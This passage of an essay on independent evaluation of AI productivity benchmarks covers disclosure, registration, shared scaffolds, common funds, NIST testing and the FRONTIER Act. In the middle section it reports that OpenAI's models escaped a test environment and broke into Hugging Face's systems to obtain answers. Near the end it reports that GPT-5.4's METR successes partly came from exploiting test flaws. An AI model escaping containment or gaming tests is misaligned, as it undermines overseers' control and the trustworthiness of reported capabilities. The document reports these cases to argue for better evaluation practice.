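Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. An operator can state who paid for the test, who has seen the tasks and solutions, and who can block publication. If Epoch AI had done this from the start, the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath could have decided whether they wanted to work for OpenAI. The main drawback is losing clients who want secrecy. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and readers can't tell how much to adjust the scores for it.

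Keeping tasks private prevents labs from training on them. Truong and colleagues would keep a benchmark's content private, including its questions and answer keys, but publish its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American university entrance test, is run roughly this way. Its questions are confidential, but its owner publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. A productivity benchmark would need a similar study of how well its scores predict what people get done at work. OpenAI's comparison of GDPval gains with ChatGPT usage comes closest, but it measures use instead of output.

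Truong and colleagues' other model is the face recognition test run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST tests every company's software on the same secret images and publishes the error rates. Canada's AI safety institute similarly argues for openness with exceptions. According to a summary by UK AISI, its British counterpart, the institute says evaluators should explain their purpose and methods but withhold details that could enable misuse or leak into training data.

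Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. An operator with private tasks therefore needs independent inspectors who are allowed to see them. The operator also has to replace tasks regularly, because labs could record them during testing.

The model being tested may also try to get the answers. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. During a test, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers.

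Truong and colleagues would hide the scoring formula as well, because labs can optimise for a formula they know. They cite economic models in which people spread their effort more widely if they don't know how an evaluator will weight their results. Secrecy might therefore encourage labs to improve at more kinds of work. But it also lets the operator choose the weights after seeing the results. On GDPx, where three labs each lead in some domains, the choice of weights could put any of them first. The operator could solve this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the formula before testing and the formula itself afterwards. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file containing the formula, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

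Registration extends this idea to the whole test. The operator writes down the models, tasks, set-up and scoring rule before running anything. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, an evaluation protocol built around registration, is meant to show readers whether the goals changed during the analysis. Suppose two models are equally good and an operator has five reasonable ways to score them. If the five results were independent, any given model would have about a 97 percent chance of coming first at least once. Real scoring rules overlap, so the chance is lower, but an operator with a favourite would still often find a rule that puts it first. Zhu's study shows the benefit, because Zhu had set a pass mark in advance and reported missing it by a tenth of a point.

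Registration makes it harder to correct mistakes. If graders find that ten tasks are broken, removing them could look like favouritism, but keeping them would make the score less accurate. The operator can publish scores with and without those tasks.

A shared scaffold prevents an operator from tuning one lab's model and neglecting the others. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends comparing models with the same tasks, scoring and budget, and with either one scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance. To measure a model's best performance, it recommends the strongest set-up a capable user would plausibly choose. A shared scaffold can understate that performance. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking tasks when its scaffold condensed earlier work to keep the important details. A larger budget can also improve performance, by up to 59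 percent in one UK AISI test that raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

OpenAI mentions its own Codex CLI as a possible shared scaffold for coding. The software is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than rival models are. It would be better to publish one score from a neutral scaffold and another from each lab's preferred one. The first helps compare the models, and the second better reflects the product a customer would buy.

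Two set-ups also require two rounds of grading. Each round costs about $107,000 for GDPval's 2,000 hours of expert time, at roughly $54 an hour based on OpenAI's cost figures.

Publishing every result prevents a lab from testing 27 versions and announcing only the one that scored highest. Labs dislike this because it reveals unreleased models and failed experiments, and they can avoid it by running public tasks on their own computers. A retest is more practical. The lab chooses its best version however it likes, and an outside operator then tests that version on new tasks. Luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over to the new ones, so the selection doesn't inflate the second score.

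Graders can't favour a lab if they don't know which files its model made. But graders in GDPval sometimes recognised models by their style, and an editor can't remove all the clues because wording and layout are part of what a client pays for. An easy check is to ask graders to guess which lab's model made each file. If their guesses are better than chance, the operator can test whether graders who recognised a model scored it differently from those who didn't.

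Outside operators could also run the labs' private tests. For example, OpenAI could give GDPval's unpublished tasks to an organisation that tests every lab's new models under the same conditions. OpenAI would then no longer decide which rivals get a score. It would still have an advantage from having studied the tasks, and its rivals would see them during testing unless they agreed not to keep the data. OpenAI already offers such an agreement to outside safety testers where needed.

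### Crash tests, audits and a common fund

An operator that adopts these safeguards on its own can drop them when they become inconvenient. Several proposals would therefore create institutions to enforce them, as other industries have done. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

One model for an independent operator is Euro NCAP, which has published crash test ratings for new European cars since 1997. Taking part is voluntary. Carmakers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get a top rating, but a Volvo got one five months later. Carmakers now design cars to do well in the tests because good ratings help sell them. Euro NCAP revises its tests from time to time and warns against comparing ratings from different versions.

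An AI equivalent could receive each model a week or more before release, run the agreed tests and publish the results on launch day, whatever they were. Labs would have no seats on its board, and it wouldn't depend on any single funder. It would also end some pointless differences in method. Anthropic once reported a SWE-bench Verified score based on 489 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477, so the two scores weren't directly comparable.

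No lab has to join, but if one with good scores did, buyers might wonder why the others hadn't. Governments and large companies could get labs to join sooner by requiring outside scores before they sign a contract.

An AI lab could give a benchmark's operator a stronger version of a model than customers get, because the operator usually connects to the lab's own computers and the lab could recognise the account. A crash tester can avoid this problem by buying a car from a dealer, as customers do. Similarly, the benchmark's operator should repeat part of the test after launch from an account that the lab can't identify.

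Financial auditing is the other common model. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. The United States created a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own.

Koivula and Tlaie want to end that direct payment in AI by having leading labs put 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by a non-profit. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, replace them after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie designed the fund for safety, but it could easily afford productivity tests as well. At $107,000 per model, $10 million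 would pay for human grading of about 90 models on a test the size of GDPval's public set.

A common fund removes most of the reason to favour one lab, but all labs would still share an interest in high scores. Bond ratings are a useful warning here. Companies that buy AI would be good additional funders because they lose money when scores are too high. But anyone can read a published score, so each buyer would prefer that others pay for the benchmark.

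Labs may not want to give up choosing their assessors. After the 2008 crisis, US lawmakers proposed having a board assign rating agencies to certain securities so that issuers could no longer shop for ratings, but the proposal never took effect. A fund for AI may therefore also need a law or pressure from large customers.

Evaluators have begun to organise as well. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, the non-profit research lab Transluce announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a new standard for their work. A shared standard can strengthen evaluators in negotiations with labs, because if they all refuse to let labs veto their results, a lab can't switch to a more obliging evaluator.

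### Government testing and the FRONTIER Act

Governments can pay for tests without depending on labs for income. NIST planned a programme similar to its face recognition test, to start in summer 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, labs volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on secret data, scores them all the same way and publishes the results. The first three tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, so they provide little evidence about office work. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on other tasks.

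But other organisations can supply data and learn how leading models perform on it. A hospital group could in principle supply purchasing requests, and NIST would test the models on them without a lab or a data seller choosing the tasks. This is not a quick solution, because the early phases will take few outside tests.

Governments have interests of their own. NIST (2026) says the aims of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is separate from the group that runs the new tests, include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China. A government tester with those aims might be fair when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic but less trusted when evaluating DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Publishing the methods and letting another country's institute repeat part of the test would help.

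*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill, is the most detailed legal proposal and would create two kinds of outside check. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to determine whether they follow their own safety framework. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

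Under the rules, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on its findings. The first rule would stop Scale AI from auditing Meta, which owns part of it. It might also exclude Mercor and Surge, if selling training data counts as a financial interest.

Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and would get access to staff and unredacted records. They would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress a critical report before regulators saw it. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days.

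But the developer still chooses its verifier. A verifier can't earn a bonus for a favourable report, but it can hope for another contract, as rating agencies did. The bill offers some protection by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if it loses its independence or missed serious faults in a model it had approved. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

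In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. It would not require anyone to check a GDPval score.

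### What carries over from safety testing

The rules on funding, access and publication carry over to productivity tests almost unchanged. Compulsory licensing is harder to justify, because an inflated score mostly costs buyers money, and large buyers can run their own trials.

The rules on set-up need more care because a lab's incentives in a productivity test are the opposite of those in a safety test. A lab may want its model to look incapable in a test of dangerous abilities, so safety testers try to get the best possible performance out of it. OpenAI's playbook treats avoidable failure to do this as a measurement error. In a productivity test, the lab wants the highest score it can get, and a very generous set-up helps its sales. The operator should test models under conditions that customers can afford and report what each success costs.

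On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects. If it had used the whole budget every time, each success would have cost about $950, while the human professionals charged an average of $633 per project. It probably spent less on many projects, but a buyer can't tell that from the success rate alone.

Access to models is easier to get for productivity tests than for safety tests, which often require a model before its release or without its usual safeguards. An operator that measures office work can usually wait for the release and pay for an account like any other customer.

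### The case for tests run by developers

Labs have good reasons to run tests themselves. They know how to get the best performance from their own models, they can test a model months before anyone else sees it, and they can afford expert graders. GDPval exists because OpenAI paid for it, and its first results ranked a competitor's model first. An outside operator with less money might have used an AI judge instead of experts. If an independent test is run badly, it can be less accurate than a good test run by a lab with a stake in the results.

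Some tests also need infrastructure that few outsiders have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company retrained its open models to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organizations outside the big labs could have repeated this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. It changed parts of the process in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. A lab could invite the same kind of review for a productivity benchmark, which would cost much less than having outsiders rerun the benchmark.

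The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, similarly presents outside assessments in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* as a way to confirm and supplement labs' own work. But reviewers can assess only what the lab shows them, and the lab can still decide which results to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, warned more broadly that results can be biased when companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". She was speaking at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

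The need for expertise is a better reason to consult labs than to let them publish their own scores. Labs can advise an outside operator on tools and settings, as OpenAI says it does for safety testers. Outsiders also have more reason than a lab advertising its model to look for errors that inflate the score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks of about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

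Outside evaluators also have weaknesses. Many are small, so losing one large customer can threaten their survival. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators' staff may own shares in a lab or hope to work for one later. Replacing evaluators regularly limits such ties, but it also loses their experience, and few organisations may be qualified to take over. Disclosing shareholdings and barring people from grading their former employers would have fewer drawbacks.

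Evaluators' dependence on labs for access is the most serious problem for tests before release. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results, and some assessors decline payment. But the contract excerpts OpenAI has published require assessors to get its written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews the reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published theirs. Still, an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body could negotiate access on the evaluators' behalf, so that a lab couldn't punish one of them for an unfavorable report without confronting the government.

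An operator that tests only released models can avoid these contracts, but its results will come out after the launch, when most buyers have already seen the lab's own figures.
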